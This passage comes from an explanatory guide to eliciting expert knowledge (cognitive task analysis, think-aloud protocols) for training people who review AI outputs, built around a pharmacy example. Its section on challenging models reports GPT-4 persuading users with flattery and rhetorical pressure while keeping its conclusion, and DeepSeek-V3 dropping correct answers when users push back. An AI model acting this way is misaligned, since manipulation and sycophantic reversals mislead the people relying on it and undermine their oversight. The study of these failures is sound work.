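An inexperienced interviewer would struggle to learn this much from the pharmacist. Laura Militello, who worked with Klein's company from 1991, notes that the critical decision method takes practice and skill, and that new interviewers can find it particularly hard to draw out a suitable incident (Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*). The US Navy wanted a method that its course designers could learn quickly, so she led a team that developed *applied cognitive task analysis*. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes three kinds of interview and a table that combines their results.

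In the *task diagram* interview, the expert divides a task into three to six steps and says which take the most skill. The pharmacist might list opening the summary, comparing it with the drug chart, checking doses, looking for missing drugs, and approving or rejecting the summary. The interviewer draws the steps in order and circles the difficult ones, perhaps checking doses and looking for missing drugs. The other interviews then focus on those steps.

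The *knowledge audit* covers aspects of expertise identified by earlier research, such as noticing things that others miss, spotting anomalies and keeping the whole situation in view. For each one, the interviewer asks for a real example, then for the cues and strategies involved, and then why a less experienced person would find it hard. A fire commander, for example, explained that when nobody can see in a burning building, he and his partner stop, hold their breath and listen for people. Novices may mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

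One question that the team wrote for the audit in the 1990s suits AI review particularly well. The interviewer asks the expert to describe times when they had to rely on experience to avoid being misled by the equipment. The stated reason is that novices usually believe whatever the equipment indicates. In 2018, researchers at the US non-profit Mitre developed a later version of the audit that adds questions about how people work with automated systems. In another optional question, the interviewer asks what scenario would teach someone humility about the job. The pharmacist's answer could supply a difficult case for training.

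In the *simulation interview*, the interviewer gives the expert a challenging scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text. The expert works through it and then names the main events and judgements in it. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, how she understands the situation, which cues led her to that view and what mistakes a newcomer might make. If several experts work through the same scenario, the interviewer can also see where they disagree.

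The results go into a *cognitive demands table*. The first row below condenses an example from the fire commanders, and the second is an invented pharmacy example.

| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common errors | Cues and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to search after an explosion | Training for other fires teaches people to start at the source | Starting at the source and working outwards | Start where victims are most likely to be, allowing for the crew's safety; check the safety sheets for dangerous chemicals |
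| Deciding whether a kidney figure is current | The summary reads well and agrees with the admission note | Checking the figure only against the admission note | Look for other drugs that do not fit the figure; open the latest blood test |

Some Navy instructors doubted this was worth doing. They thought sailors learned such skills on the ship, and feared that writing expertise down would produce lists of procedures that missed the real skill. The same objection applies to a table like this one, since a new pharmacist could memorise the second row and still fail to recognise a drug that doesn't fit.

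To test the method, Militello and colleagues recruited 23 graduate students with no experience of cognitive task analysis. The students interviewed either fire commanders or naval electronic-warfare technicians, who identify and assess radar and other signals that may indicate a threat. All attended a two-hour introduction, and roughly half also attended a six-hour workshop on the method. The others planned their interviews as they liked. Each student led one interview, observed another, and turned the results into training materials.

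When students used the method to study firefighting, an experienced instructor rated 92% of their learning objectives as accurate and judged about 95% of the information in their tables to be things only experienced people would know. In electronic warfare, only 54% of their learning objectives were accurate. The researchers suspect that the students struggled with the unfamiliar technical language, because the raters could often tell what a student meant even though the wording was wrong. A hospital that sends an interviewer with no knowledge of pharmacy could have the same problem.

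But the researchers found few differences between these students and those who had planned their own interviews. Students trained in the method were more confident about leading an interview, averaging 4.18 on a five-point scale against 3.25, but confident interviewers don't necessarily gather better material. The groups were small and the students varied a great deal. The introduction had also shown everyone how to fill in a cognitive demands table, and some of the untrained students may have used it to plan their questions. If so, knowing what to look for may matter more than following a particular set of interviews.

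### Which method to use

| | Critical decision method | Applied cognitive task analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the expert | Up to two hours exploring one incident, though some interviews are much shorter | 10 to 30 minutes for a task diagram and about an hour for a knowledge audit, with more time for a simulation interview |
| Interviewer skill | Considerable practice, plus knowledge of the field | Novices produced usable material after about eight hours of workshops, but knowledge of the field still matters |
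| What it yields | A detailed account of how one case unfolded | Short examples from several parts of the job, with newcomers' likely errors |

The applied method may not save the expert much time. The students in the evaluation had three hours for each interview, and a researcher using the critical decision method could finish in less time. The applied method saves time mostly because interviewers learn it faster and its note-taking forms make the results easier to analyse.

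Militello and colleagues suspect that, in return for these savings, the applied method produces more superficial information than the critical decision method. Their study did not compare the two, so the size of any difference is unknown. Losing detail seems likely to matter for AI review. The interviewer had to go through the same few minutes repeatedly before the pharmacist revealed that she had initially accepted the kidney figure, and a knowledge audit would probably have moved on to another example.

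Brown and colleagues recommend the critical decision method for studying the decision itself, and the applied method for finding out what skills a whole task requires. A hospital starting from nothing could use both, first making a task diagram to show which parts of the review take skill, then using critical decision interviews to explore errors in those parts. Researchers have also combined the knowledge audit with the critical decision method in a single interview.

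Guidelines suggest interviewing at least three to five experts. This is a small number for a statistical study, but many pharmacies would have trouble finding even three people who are demonstrably good at catching AI errors. Interviewing more average reviewers would not make up for the shortage.

### How intelligence analysts judge reports

Intelligence analysts spend much of their time judging whether reports are reliable, important or incomplete, so their work resembles AI review more closely than surgery or firefighting does. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021), in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis to support the design*, used the critical decision method with six experienced defence intelligence analysts. Each analyst described a memorable piece of work in a video interview of about 30 to 45 minutes. One researcher grouped their statements into themes and drew a diagram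 for each analyst, who checked it for accuracy. Every theme could be traced to the transcripts.

The researchers then worked out what someone would have to know to do what each analyst described. In a batch of reports, two things stood out to one analyst because they might be a new capability or activity in a new area. Noticing this required knowing which capabilities already existed and what normally happened in that area. A reviewer of AI outputs needs similar background knowledge to recognize when an output is unusual.

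Another analyst said that nobody can research everything, and that the ability to judge when the work is sufficient comes with time. The same analyst submitted assessments to colleagues, and said that a reader who could not see why a finding mattered had found a gap. This is a way to check for omissions from a report, where automation bias is also hard to resist.

The study is less useful for teaching these skills. The researchers suggest that analysts could develop them by reading reports, working with customers, talking to peers and defending their conclusions. These suggestions are sensible, but they largely amount to gaining more experience on the job. The interviews also concerned the analysts' own work rather than AI outputs, and a single researcher did the coding. Checking the diagrams protected against misquoting the analysts but could not show that the researchers had correctly inferred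 what expertise each task required.

### Language models as interviewers and analysts

Interviews of this kind take a lot of work, and coding the transcripts takes more, so researchers have tried to hand some of it to AI systems. In *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson (2025) reviews 15 studies of cognitive task analysis and automation and favours keeping a person involved throughout.

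The most informative comparison in the review comes from a 2025 study of transport work by van den Bent and colleagues. According to Johnson, AI-led interviews took 10 minutes and human-led interviews took 35. The researchers turned both sets into ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts and the relations between them. The ontologies from the AI-led interviews lacked about 20 to 30% of the concepts in those from the human-led interviews. On average, the expert had also not mentioned 19 to 32% of the AI-generated content.

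The shorter interviews may partly explain the missing concepts, and a system that asked more follow-up questions might recover some of them. The added content is a more serious problem for training, because an invented cue can sound as plausible as a real one, and a trainer without the pharmacist's skill cannot easily tell them apart. One remedy is to link every item to the transcript passage that supports it and have the expert check the result, much as Hepenstal and colleagues did without AI. But the expert would then be reviewing an AI output about her own expertise, and she may be inclined to accept a well-phrased reason that she never had.

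AI may be more useful in a supporting role. In an aviation study that Johnson describes, a system followed an interview led by a person and quietly alerted the interviewer when an important topic had not come up. Experts rated these interviews as equally thorough and less repetitive. A 2019 language-processing system used for analysis detected about 47% of relevant phrases and 74% of the relations between them. That system is old by the standards of the field, so its results are weak evidence about current language models.

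All of this evidence should be treated with caution. Johnson's review has an empty citation after its claim about how many steps experts omit, and its citation of "Smith & Doe (2019)" looks like a placeholder. Its averages also combine studies that differ widely in design. Before relying on an AI interviewer, a hospital could run a small comparison in which a person and a current model interview similar experts for the same length of time, and the experts mark what each account missed or made up.

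### Whether experts remember correctly

A more basic objection is that, whoever asks the questions, people partly rebuild a past event when they recall it, filling gaps with what usually happens or what makes sense. The pharmacist also knows how her case ended, so the potassium treatment now looks like an obvious clue. She may sincerely believe that it made her go back, even if she was actually checking the blood tests of every patient over 80 that morning.

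Brown and colleagues accept that experts may forget details or later invent a stronger reason for a decision. They reply that telling the story back helps people recall it accurately, and that the method is meant to uncover how an expert dealt with a case and need not establish exactly what happened or which decision was correct. That may satisfy a researcher who studies how managers understand their own work, but it is less reassuring for a trainer, because new reviewers will act on what the expert says. If the pharmacist stopped because of age, teaching reviewers to look for potassium treatments would not reproduce her results.

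Militello cites research from 1987 in which people reported incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview. This is some evidence that interviewees don't make up a new story each time. But someone can also consistently repeat a wrong explanation, and describing it in detail to an interviewer may fix it in their mind.

In research on nurses, critical decision interviews produced findings that a separate group of nurses judged to be accurate, useful and specific. The findings also included aspects of nursing expertise that existing training materials lacked. A cue can therefore be worth teaching even if the expert is wrong about when she used it. In the pharmacy, a trainer could search past records for patients with a normal kidney figure and a new potassium treatment, and count how often the figure turned out to be out of date. If it often was, the cue is useful even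 if something else made the pharmacist stop that morning.

AI review also leaves better records than a fire does. The hospital may still have the original summary, the blood test and a log of which screens the pharmacist opened. An interviewer who goes through these with her soon after the case can confirm that she read past the kidney line before opening the results, but not why she did. The question "What first made you doubt it?" assumes there was a moment of doubt, so the interviewer should ask it after she has told the story freely. Interviewing several pharmacists separately makes it harder for one person's mistaken theory to become the official method.

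Researchers can also shorten the delay by supplying the case themselves. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anaesthetists worked through realistic simulated emergencies and researchers used interviews to draw out their decisions. In the interviews for *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, nine members of heart-surgery teams responded to video clips of a bypass operation. The interviews yielded 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies.

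For AI review, the equivalent would be to give several pharmacists the same summaries, some with planted errors, and interview each pharmacist straight afterwards. The interviewer would know what was wrong with every summary, including those that everybody approved. But the pharmacists may still review more carefully than they normally would, and even after a few minutes they may describe their reasoning as neater than it was. Asking them to think aloud while they review removes most of that delay.

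## Recording how experts reason while they review

In the *think-aloud method*, a person voices her thoughts as she works and a researcher records them. The pharmacist would think aloud while reading the summary, so nobody would have to rely on her memory of the case. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed much of the theory behind the method, including an account of when speaking changes a person's thinking.

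### Asking for thoughts but not reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, sort what people say about their thinking into three levels. Level 1 is voicing a thought that is already in words, such as a dose a pharmacist is repeating to herself. Level 2 is putting a thought into words for the first time, such as the look of a spot on a scan. Level 3 takes extra thinking, often because the researcher has asked for something the person would not otherwise have paid attention to.

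Giving reasons is usually Level 3. People often act without a reason in mind, so if a researcher asks for one, they have to work it out and may get it wrong. Asking people to mention only certain things also adds work, as in the experiments Ericsson and Simon cite where drivers had to report every traffic hazard they saw. If a trainer tells the pharmacist to speak up whenever a line looks suspicious, she may start hunting for suspicious lines and find some she would normally have missed.

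The researcher asks the expert to concentrate on the task and say whatever she is thinking, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Many people explain themselves out of habit, so *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends a few warm-up tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone thinking aloud properly speaks mostly in fragments, such as "carry the 2" and "let's see", and rarely corrects herself.

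An expert who explains her reasoning to a listener has to spell out her thoughts and check that they make sense, and she tends to adopt a more orderly method because it is easier to describe. Her performance often changes, usually for the better. A pharmacist who had to justify every line might open the laboratory results for every patient. She would catch more errors, but the recording would show her working more carefully than she normally does when she has forty summaries to review.

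This effect is useful in teaching. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. A trainer can get both benefits by recording the review first and asking for explanations afterwards.

Ericsson and Simon found no sign that merely voicing thoughts changes how people think, and their 1993 review discussed around 30 new studies. But Peebles (2013) found that people who thought aloud while studying line graphs with three variables did significantly worse than people who studied them in silence. Graphs may be a special case because the reader has to translate them into words, but anyone who reviews an AI-written data analysis will have to read graphs. A trainer can check whether thinking aloud hurts reviewers' performance by having them assess some outputs aloud and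 others silently, then comparing how many errors they catch.

### Transcripts, screens and replays

Researchers usually record the screen too, because a transcript of fragments means little unless they can see what the person was looking at. In this invented recording, the pharmacist reviews the summary with the outdated kidney figure.

| What she says | What the screen shows | Code |
|---|---|---|
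| "Eighty-one... kidneys fine... full dose, okay" | The kidney line of the summary | Accepts a figure |
| Nothing | Six drugs scroll past in four seconds | None |
| "Potassium binder... since yesterday?" | The scrolling stops | Notices a drug that does not fit |
| "Hang on, kidneys were..." | The kidney line again | Returns to an accepted figure |
| "There'll be bloods" | Laboratory results, sorted by date | Looks for evidence the tool did not use |
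| "Oh, that's much worse" | The latest kidney result | Finds a conflict |

The recording helps show whether the pharmacist stopped because of the potassium treatment, which an interview could not settle. She read out the patient's age and carried on, and she went back only after reaching the treatment. The patient's age may still have made her more alert, but it did not stop her by itself.

Before coding a transcript, the researcher lists the ways someone with the right knowledge could do the task. This makes it easier to recognise a method from a few muttered words. Two people then code the same passages separately and compare results, since they might disagree about whether the expert checked something carefully or noticed it by luck.

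The four silent seconds are a problem because the pharmacist may have judged six drugs or none. Eye tracking could show whether she looked at each line, but not what she made of it. The researcher can also replay that part of the video straight afterwards and ask what she remembers thinking. This is better than asking why she usually skips such lines, because Ericsson and Simon warn that people answer general questions by piecing together whatever they happen to recall.

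An expert who watches a replay of her review may see herself scroll and infer the reason, as a stranger could, instead of remembering it. Ericsson and Simon cite research by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no more accurate than observers. The researcher should therefore keep the expert's comments on the replay separate from what she said during the review.

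A language model could write the think-aloud records to save time, but they may read too smoothly and lack the hesitations and wrong turns a trainer needs. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared a model's continuations of learners' spoken thoughts with what the learners actually said next, and its subtitle describes the model as overly coherent, verbose and confident. The model was imitating novices, so an imitation of an expert might differ.

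### Comparing experts with novices

A recording of one expert contains a lot that has nothing to do with her skill. For example, a pharmacist may always read the patient's name twice, but so may everyone else in the pharmacy. To find the habits that matter, researchers give experts and novices the same material and look for what only the experts do.

In *Problem-Solving Processes of College Students* (1950), Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder describe giving weaker students the think-aloud records of stronger ones, so that they could compare the stronger students' approach with their own. ShadowBox, a more recent training method, builds on this idea.

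In the pharmacy, both groups would review the same summaries, including some with no errors. The novices might open the laboratory results as often as the experts do, but for drugs that the kidneys barely affect. In that case, a trainer who had recorded only experts might teach everyone to open the results more often, when the novices need to learn which drugs require it.

### Fact checkers, historians and students

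In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) used this design to study how people judge websites. They started with historians, who evaluate sources for a living, but added professional fact checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations because most historians work with printed documents. The final sample was ten historians, ten fact checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University.

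Each person worked through six tasks in about 45 minutes, using live websites and thinking aloud. They could click on anything, open new tabs and search elsewhere. The researchers recorded the screen and audio. During a task, they spoke mainly to repeat instructions, warn people about the time, or ask what someone who had gone completely silent was thinking. The paper reports three of the tasks in detail.

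In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional organisation of pediatricians in the world, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looked scientific, with an abstract, references and a doctor as its author. Another task used minimumwage.com, which presents itself as a research institute's project. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both. In the last task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security.

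| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds; two never left | 100 seconds; nine never left |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Score for finding who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
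| Average time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

All the fact checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College's. The recordings show what the fact checkers did differently. One looked at the minimumwage.com article for six seconds, then opened the site's "About" page, which named the institute. She found the institute's description of itself useless and searched for its name in a new tab. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry that called the institute a front group. She then followed the entry's source to a radio story and searched the story's text for the institute's name. She returned to the original site only after these steps, which took a little over two minutes.

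Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page quickly to see what others say about it. Most historians and students read "vertically", staying on the site and judging it by its own contents. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references below the College's article, and several trusted the article more because of them. Historians learn to go to original documents, and this training slowed one of them in the lawsuit task. He spent nearly three minutes searching a court document for the backer, whom it never mentioned.

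In the lawsuit task, however, the fact checkers took longer than the students, partly because they read through the search results before clicking on any. They were also more likely to confirm the answer in a reliable source. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for this task as for the College's site, probably because of a copying error, so the separate comparison between fact checkers and students (p = 0.016) is the more reliable result.

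The contrast is striking but doesn't prove that lateral reading caused the better judgements. The groups also differed in age, and some historians did not know how to search for an exact phrase. The scoring for minimumwage.com gave lateral readers some advantage, because participants earned points for discovering who was behind the site, which lateral reading is good at revealing. Two historians worked much like the fact checkers and did well, which suggests that reading laterally matters more than profession. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that, with only ten people in each professional group, a different sample could have produced different results.

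### From the recordings to the classroom

Many schools and libraries had been teaching students to judge websites with checklists of 10 to 30 questions. The checklists cover features such as a named author, a reference list or contact details, all of which the owner of a misleading site can supply. The fact checkers never used a checklist. Wineburg and McGrew concluded that schools should teach students to leave the site instead, and later published the research in a journal as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019).

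The research group then took the habit into ordinary schools, studying it across a school district in *A District-Wide Field Study in High School Government Classes* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021). Ravitch (2021) reports, in *Stanford study high school students lack digital skills to spot fake news*, that experiments have shown that strategies based on what fact checkers do improve students' skills. Her blog post is too brief and second-hand to establish how large the improvement was or how long it lasted. Still, evidence that the lessons help students supports the habit better than the original comparison does, because a trial can compare students who had the lessons with similar students who did not.

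Ravitch's post also quotes Wineburg on what to teach first. Wineburg compares this to teaching learner drivers to stop at red lights before explaining how a catalytic converter works. A trainer in the pharmacy could start with one habit, such as opening the latest blood test, and leave the subtler cues for later.

All this research concerns web sources, which readers can judge largely by finding out who runs them. Knowing which company made a chatbot is much less useful for judging whether one sentence in its answer is true, since the chatbot gives right and wrong answers in the same tone. The reviewer would have to look up particular claims, and a source that the chatbot cites may not support what it wrote. Testing lateral reading on chatbot answers would therefore require new tasks with known errors.

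The pharmacist already does something similar when she leaves both the summary and the admission note and opens the laboratory results.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, recorded people as they judged AI advice. The participants had to decide whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung disease. The main experiment had 47 novices, about half of them medical students and the rest doctors with up to a year of clinical experience. They first practised thinking aloud, following the practical guide *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994).

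Each novice diagnosed three patients. For the first, they had only a CT image. For the other two, they also had a table of lung measurements and a recommendation, "COPD" or "NO COPD", which they believed came from an AI system with 90% accuracy. In fact, the researchers had chosen one correct recommendation and one wrong one, in random order. The image and the measurements always supported the correct diagnosis.

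The novices were right 90% of the time with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Without any advice they were right 77% of the time, but that condition always came first and lacked the measurements, so the comparison is less exact.

The recordings show how the wrong advice misled novices. Of the 44 who noticed it, 36 had initially reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 ended with it, so at least 12 gave up a right answer. A log of final answers would have shown 20 wrong diagnoses, but not that most of these novices had initially read the evidence correctly. They would probably benefit more from practice at handling a disagreement than from more teaching about lungs.

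Jussupow and colleagues found several ways of handling one:

- **Deciding by trust.** Some compared their faith in the system with their faith in themselves and looked no further. One novice concluded that the patient had COPD, noticed that the tool disagreed, wondered how accurate each of them was, and followed the tool.
- **Rechecking only one's own reasoning.** Others went over the same evidence again to justify their first answer, without considering why the AI might have disagreed.
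- **Looking only for an explanation of the advice.** One participant saw clear signs of COPD but settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit the system's "NO COPD".
- **Examining both.** A few retraced their own reasoning and also looked for evidence that could support the AI. One participant returned to the image, considered the features that might point to a healthy lung, and still rejected the wrong advice.

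People could also reach the right answer for a bad reason. One novice rejected wrong advice because she thought an odd lung measurement had misled the system, but none of the measurements was misleading. The same habit could lead her to dismiss correct advice. People who explained the advice away like this were about as confident as those who examined both sides, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have distinguished the two groups.

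When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 46% among novices without clinical experience, 65% among novices with some, and 67% among 12 experienced radiologists. Experience may help, but the radiologists' results did not differ significantly from the novices'. Eight of the 12 radiologists also used a version of the experiment that showed the advice later. The radiologists ignored correct advice more often, too.

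Another 21 novices also used the version with later advice, in which participants saw the image and measurements before the recommendation. Fewer participants based their first opinion on the advice, but more ignored it when it conflicted with their own view. A trainer could similarly have the pharmacist look at the patient's latest results before opening the AI's draft, but this might make her too quick to reject good summaries.

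Jussupow and colleagues argue that examining both sides is the only approach that works whether the advice is right or wrong. The claim is plausible, but they derived the patterns from the same recordings they used to judge them, and few novices examined both sides. They also note that this approach takes more time and may not suit every busy clinic.

### Recording people who check language models

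The COPD advice was a single recommendation about one patient. A language model's answer may contain dozens of claims, so a researcher would also need to record which ones the reviewer chose to check. Someone reviewing an AI-written data analysis might rerun a calculation or open the original data, and the recording should capture the calculation and data as well as the finished report. An agent log, which lists the steps an AI system took, can be too long to read in full, so the most useful part of the recording may be where the reviewer stopped scrolling and what she had just seen.

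The researcher could plant errors in all three kinds of output and compare how experts and novices review them, as Wineburg and McGrew compared how experts and novices evaluated websites. The set should also include correct outputs that look odd, so that the recordings capture false alarms too.

### What recordings miss

Ericsson and Simon wrote in 1980 that once thinking becomes automatic, it leaves few or no intermediate thoughts to voice. In 1998 they reported that experts who think aloud do voice planning, evaluation and reasoning. Both can be true if experts have more to say about difficult cases than routine ones. The pharmacist might talk at length about the conflicting kidney results but say nothing about the ten summaries she approved, even though a newcomer may lack her ability to recognise those ten as harmless.

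Set tasks are also artificial. Wineburg and McGrew admit that it must be odd to judge websites someone else chose while a researcher gives one-minute warnings. The physicians could not ask a colleague for advice, although several wanted to. In the pharmacy, the planted errors would probably be the main distortion, since nearly every summary is fine on an ordinary morning.

Research on chess offers a way to check how much the difference between set tasks and ordinary work matters. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot showed strong players positions from unfamiliar games and had them think aloud while choosing a move. Later research found that performance on such tasks closely matches tournament strength. A hospital could similarly compare the errors each pharmacist catches in the set summaries with those she catches on the ward. If the pharmacists who do best in one setting do poorly in the other,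 the hospital should change the set tasks before teaching anyone from the recordings.

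## Deciding which expert practices to copy

By this stage, a trainer may have notes on dozens of habits of experienced reviewers. Some catch errors, some harmlessly save time, and some let errors through. The trainer can't tell which is which from a reviewer's years of experience, because people can keep a bad habit for years if they never find out about the errors it lets through. The breast radiologists who dismissed AI marks after a glance had seen a great many of them, but nobody knows how many of those marks were right.

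### Shortcuts and old habits

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers all used *agents*, which are AI systems that plan and carry out work such as writing code, with little help. Most used them every day, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. They described four kinds of oversight work:

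- **Control set beforehand.** They wrote standing instructions for the agent, or listed things it must never delete.
- **Joint planning.** They drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces that they could test separately.
- **Live monitoring.** They watched the agent's log and stopped it if it went wrong. Few did this, and usually only at a glance.
- **Later review.** They read, tested and corrected the finished code.

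A trainer who only watches people check finished outputs would miss the control and planning that come earlier. In the pharmacy, the equivalent might be setting the tool to leave a dose blank unless it has a kidney result from the past day.

The developers had the most trouble with later review. There was a lot of code, they found it hard to follow because they had not written it, and they had to reread it whenever the agent fixed something. They coped by taking shortcuts.

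| Shortcut | Why it is tempting | How an error could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the code by the agent's plan | The plan is much easier to check | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof of correct code | Test results are quicker to read than code | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Skimming the output and the agent's reasons | It covers a lot of material quickly | The reasons may not match what the agent did |
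| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer cannot judge the details | Nobody has really checked them |

Several developers pointed out that relying on tests is only as safe as the tests are good. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when the results agreed. Agreement helps only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

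Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Two of the researchers at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or were ways of coping, and they settled it by looking at the developers' motives. Motives explain why people take a shortcut, but a trainer deciding whether to teach it needs to know how many faults it lets through, which an interview study cannot measure. The developers did not all agree on what was safe. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked.

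Experience with a task can also lead people to redo it when their job is to oversee an AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The participants worked in four groups, two from computer science and two from psychology, and had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most of them started grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they later agreed was inefficient. One participant blamed the layout of the answers for a return to old grading habits.

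Afterwards, the groups suggested checking only some of the tests, such as those with unusual answers or answers given no points or full points, because they expected the AI to do worst on these. Some wanted to focus on students who might fail because the AI had been too strict, and others on whatever was easy or fun to check. The choice affects which errors a reviewer can find, since someone who checks only answers with full points won't find students who deserved more.

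Faas and colleagues studied how people approached and experienced the task, but did not compare how many grading errors each approach found. Regrading may well be the most accurate method for any single answer. In the pharmacy, the same approach would mean writing every summary from scratch. That would probably catch the outdated kidney figure, but it would leave little reason to have the tool.

### Arguing with the model

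Chatbot users can also check an answer by challenging it. This often works with a human colleague, who may think again and admit a mistake if unsure. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried it with GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how the replies changed as the consultants pushed harder. GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its recommendation. It then added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, without changing its conclusion. If the consultants still objected, it used a wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and friendly language.

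Walsh reports 72 consultants, while the summary of a Harvard Business Review article by Stackpole (2026), *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The 72 may be those who tried to validate the output. More importantly, Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation. He also notes that the model dates from 2023.

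Other models give in too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that when the user asked DeepSeek-V3 whether it was sure, it changed 60% of its wrong answers but also 27% of its right ones. A casually assertive rebuttal raised these figures to 97% and 70%. If 90 of 100 answers were right, asking "Are you sure?" would change about six wrong answers and 24 right ones, so a reviewer who took every change as a sign of error would usually be mistaken.

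A reviewer who has learned from long experience what one model's reaction to a challenge means may therefore be wrong about the next model. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, and *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends presenting the answer for evaluation in a new session. Checking against outside evidence should carry over better to new models, because it does not depend on how the model reacts. For example, a reviewer can check the kidney result in a summary against the latest blood test, whether the tool defends the summary or apologises for it.

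### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposing views of intuition. Kahneman had studied how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, had studied experts whose intuitions served them well. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning details that reliably go with what happens next, and people must have a chance to learn these cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted, since people without the skill can feel just as sure.

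A task can be regular enough to learn even when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn ways of playing that reliably improve their odds.

AI review only partly meets the first condition. The pharmacist's medical cues are regular because failing kidneys raise potassium whichever software the hospital uses. Her cues about the tool are less dependable. She may have learned that it misses results from after admission, but the supplier could fix this next month and introduce a different fault. Her sense of which summaries "look off" would then be out of date, but it would feel the same to her, so she might not notice.

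Feedback is an even bigger problem. When the pharmacist doubts a summary, she checks the blood tests and knows within a minute whether she was right. When she approves a bad summary, the patient may become ill days later on another ward, and perhaps nobody connects the illness to her decision. She therefore learns a good deal about her false alarms but very little about the errors she misses. Developers' tests reveal some faults quickly, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

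A hospital can improve both conditions. A second pharmacist could check a random sample of approved summaries every week and tell the first what she missed. Trainers could also record which version of the tool each cue came from and recheck the cues about the tool after every update. Until the hospital does this, the pharmacist's intuitions about kidneys deserve more trust than those about the software.

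### Choosing whom to copy

The easiest way to find good reviewers is *peer nomination*, which means asking people in the workplace whose judgement they rely on. Colleagues know who explains things well and who notices what others miss. But they rarely see the errors that someone approved, so they may name whoever is senior, confident or good at explaining. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly recruited developers through professional contacts and further recommendations, and selected them by self-reported experience. That is a sensible way to find heavy users of agents, but the developers didn't have to show that they caught errors. A hospital could use nominations to decide whom to test.

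*Measured success* means giving reviewers cases with known answers and counting how many errors they catch and how many good outputs they reject. This is the most direct evidence, but a high score on a small test may be luck. Suppose that 20 pharmacists each review summaries containing ten planted errors, and each has an even chance of catching each error. The chance that at least one of them catches eight or more is about two in three, but that person would be no more skilled than the others, and a trainer would have no reason to copy them. Testing the top scorers again on new cases helps to separate skill from luck.

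Sometimes nobody knows the right answers, or finding them out would take years. In 2003, Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure for such situations in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. They argued that an expert must give different judgements to cases that differ, and similar judgements to cases that are alike. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio* combines the two:

**ratio = variation between different cases ÷ variation on repeated cases**

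In this invented example, three pharmacists rate four summaries from 0 (safe) to 10 (dangerous). Some weeks later, they see the same summaries again, with the patients' names changed so that the pharmacists are less likely to remember the summaries.

| Summary | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: outdated kidney figure and full dose | 9, 7 | 2, 1 | 7, 3 |
| Wrong: lists a drug that a doctor stopped yesterday | 7, 9 | 1, 2 | 4, 8 |
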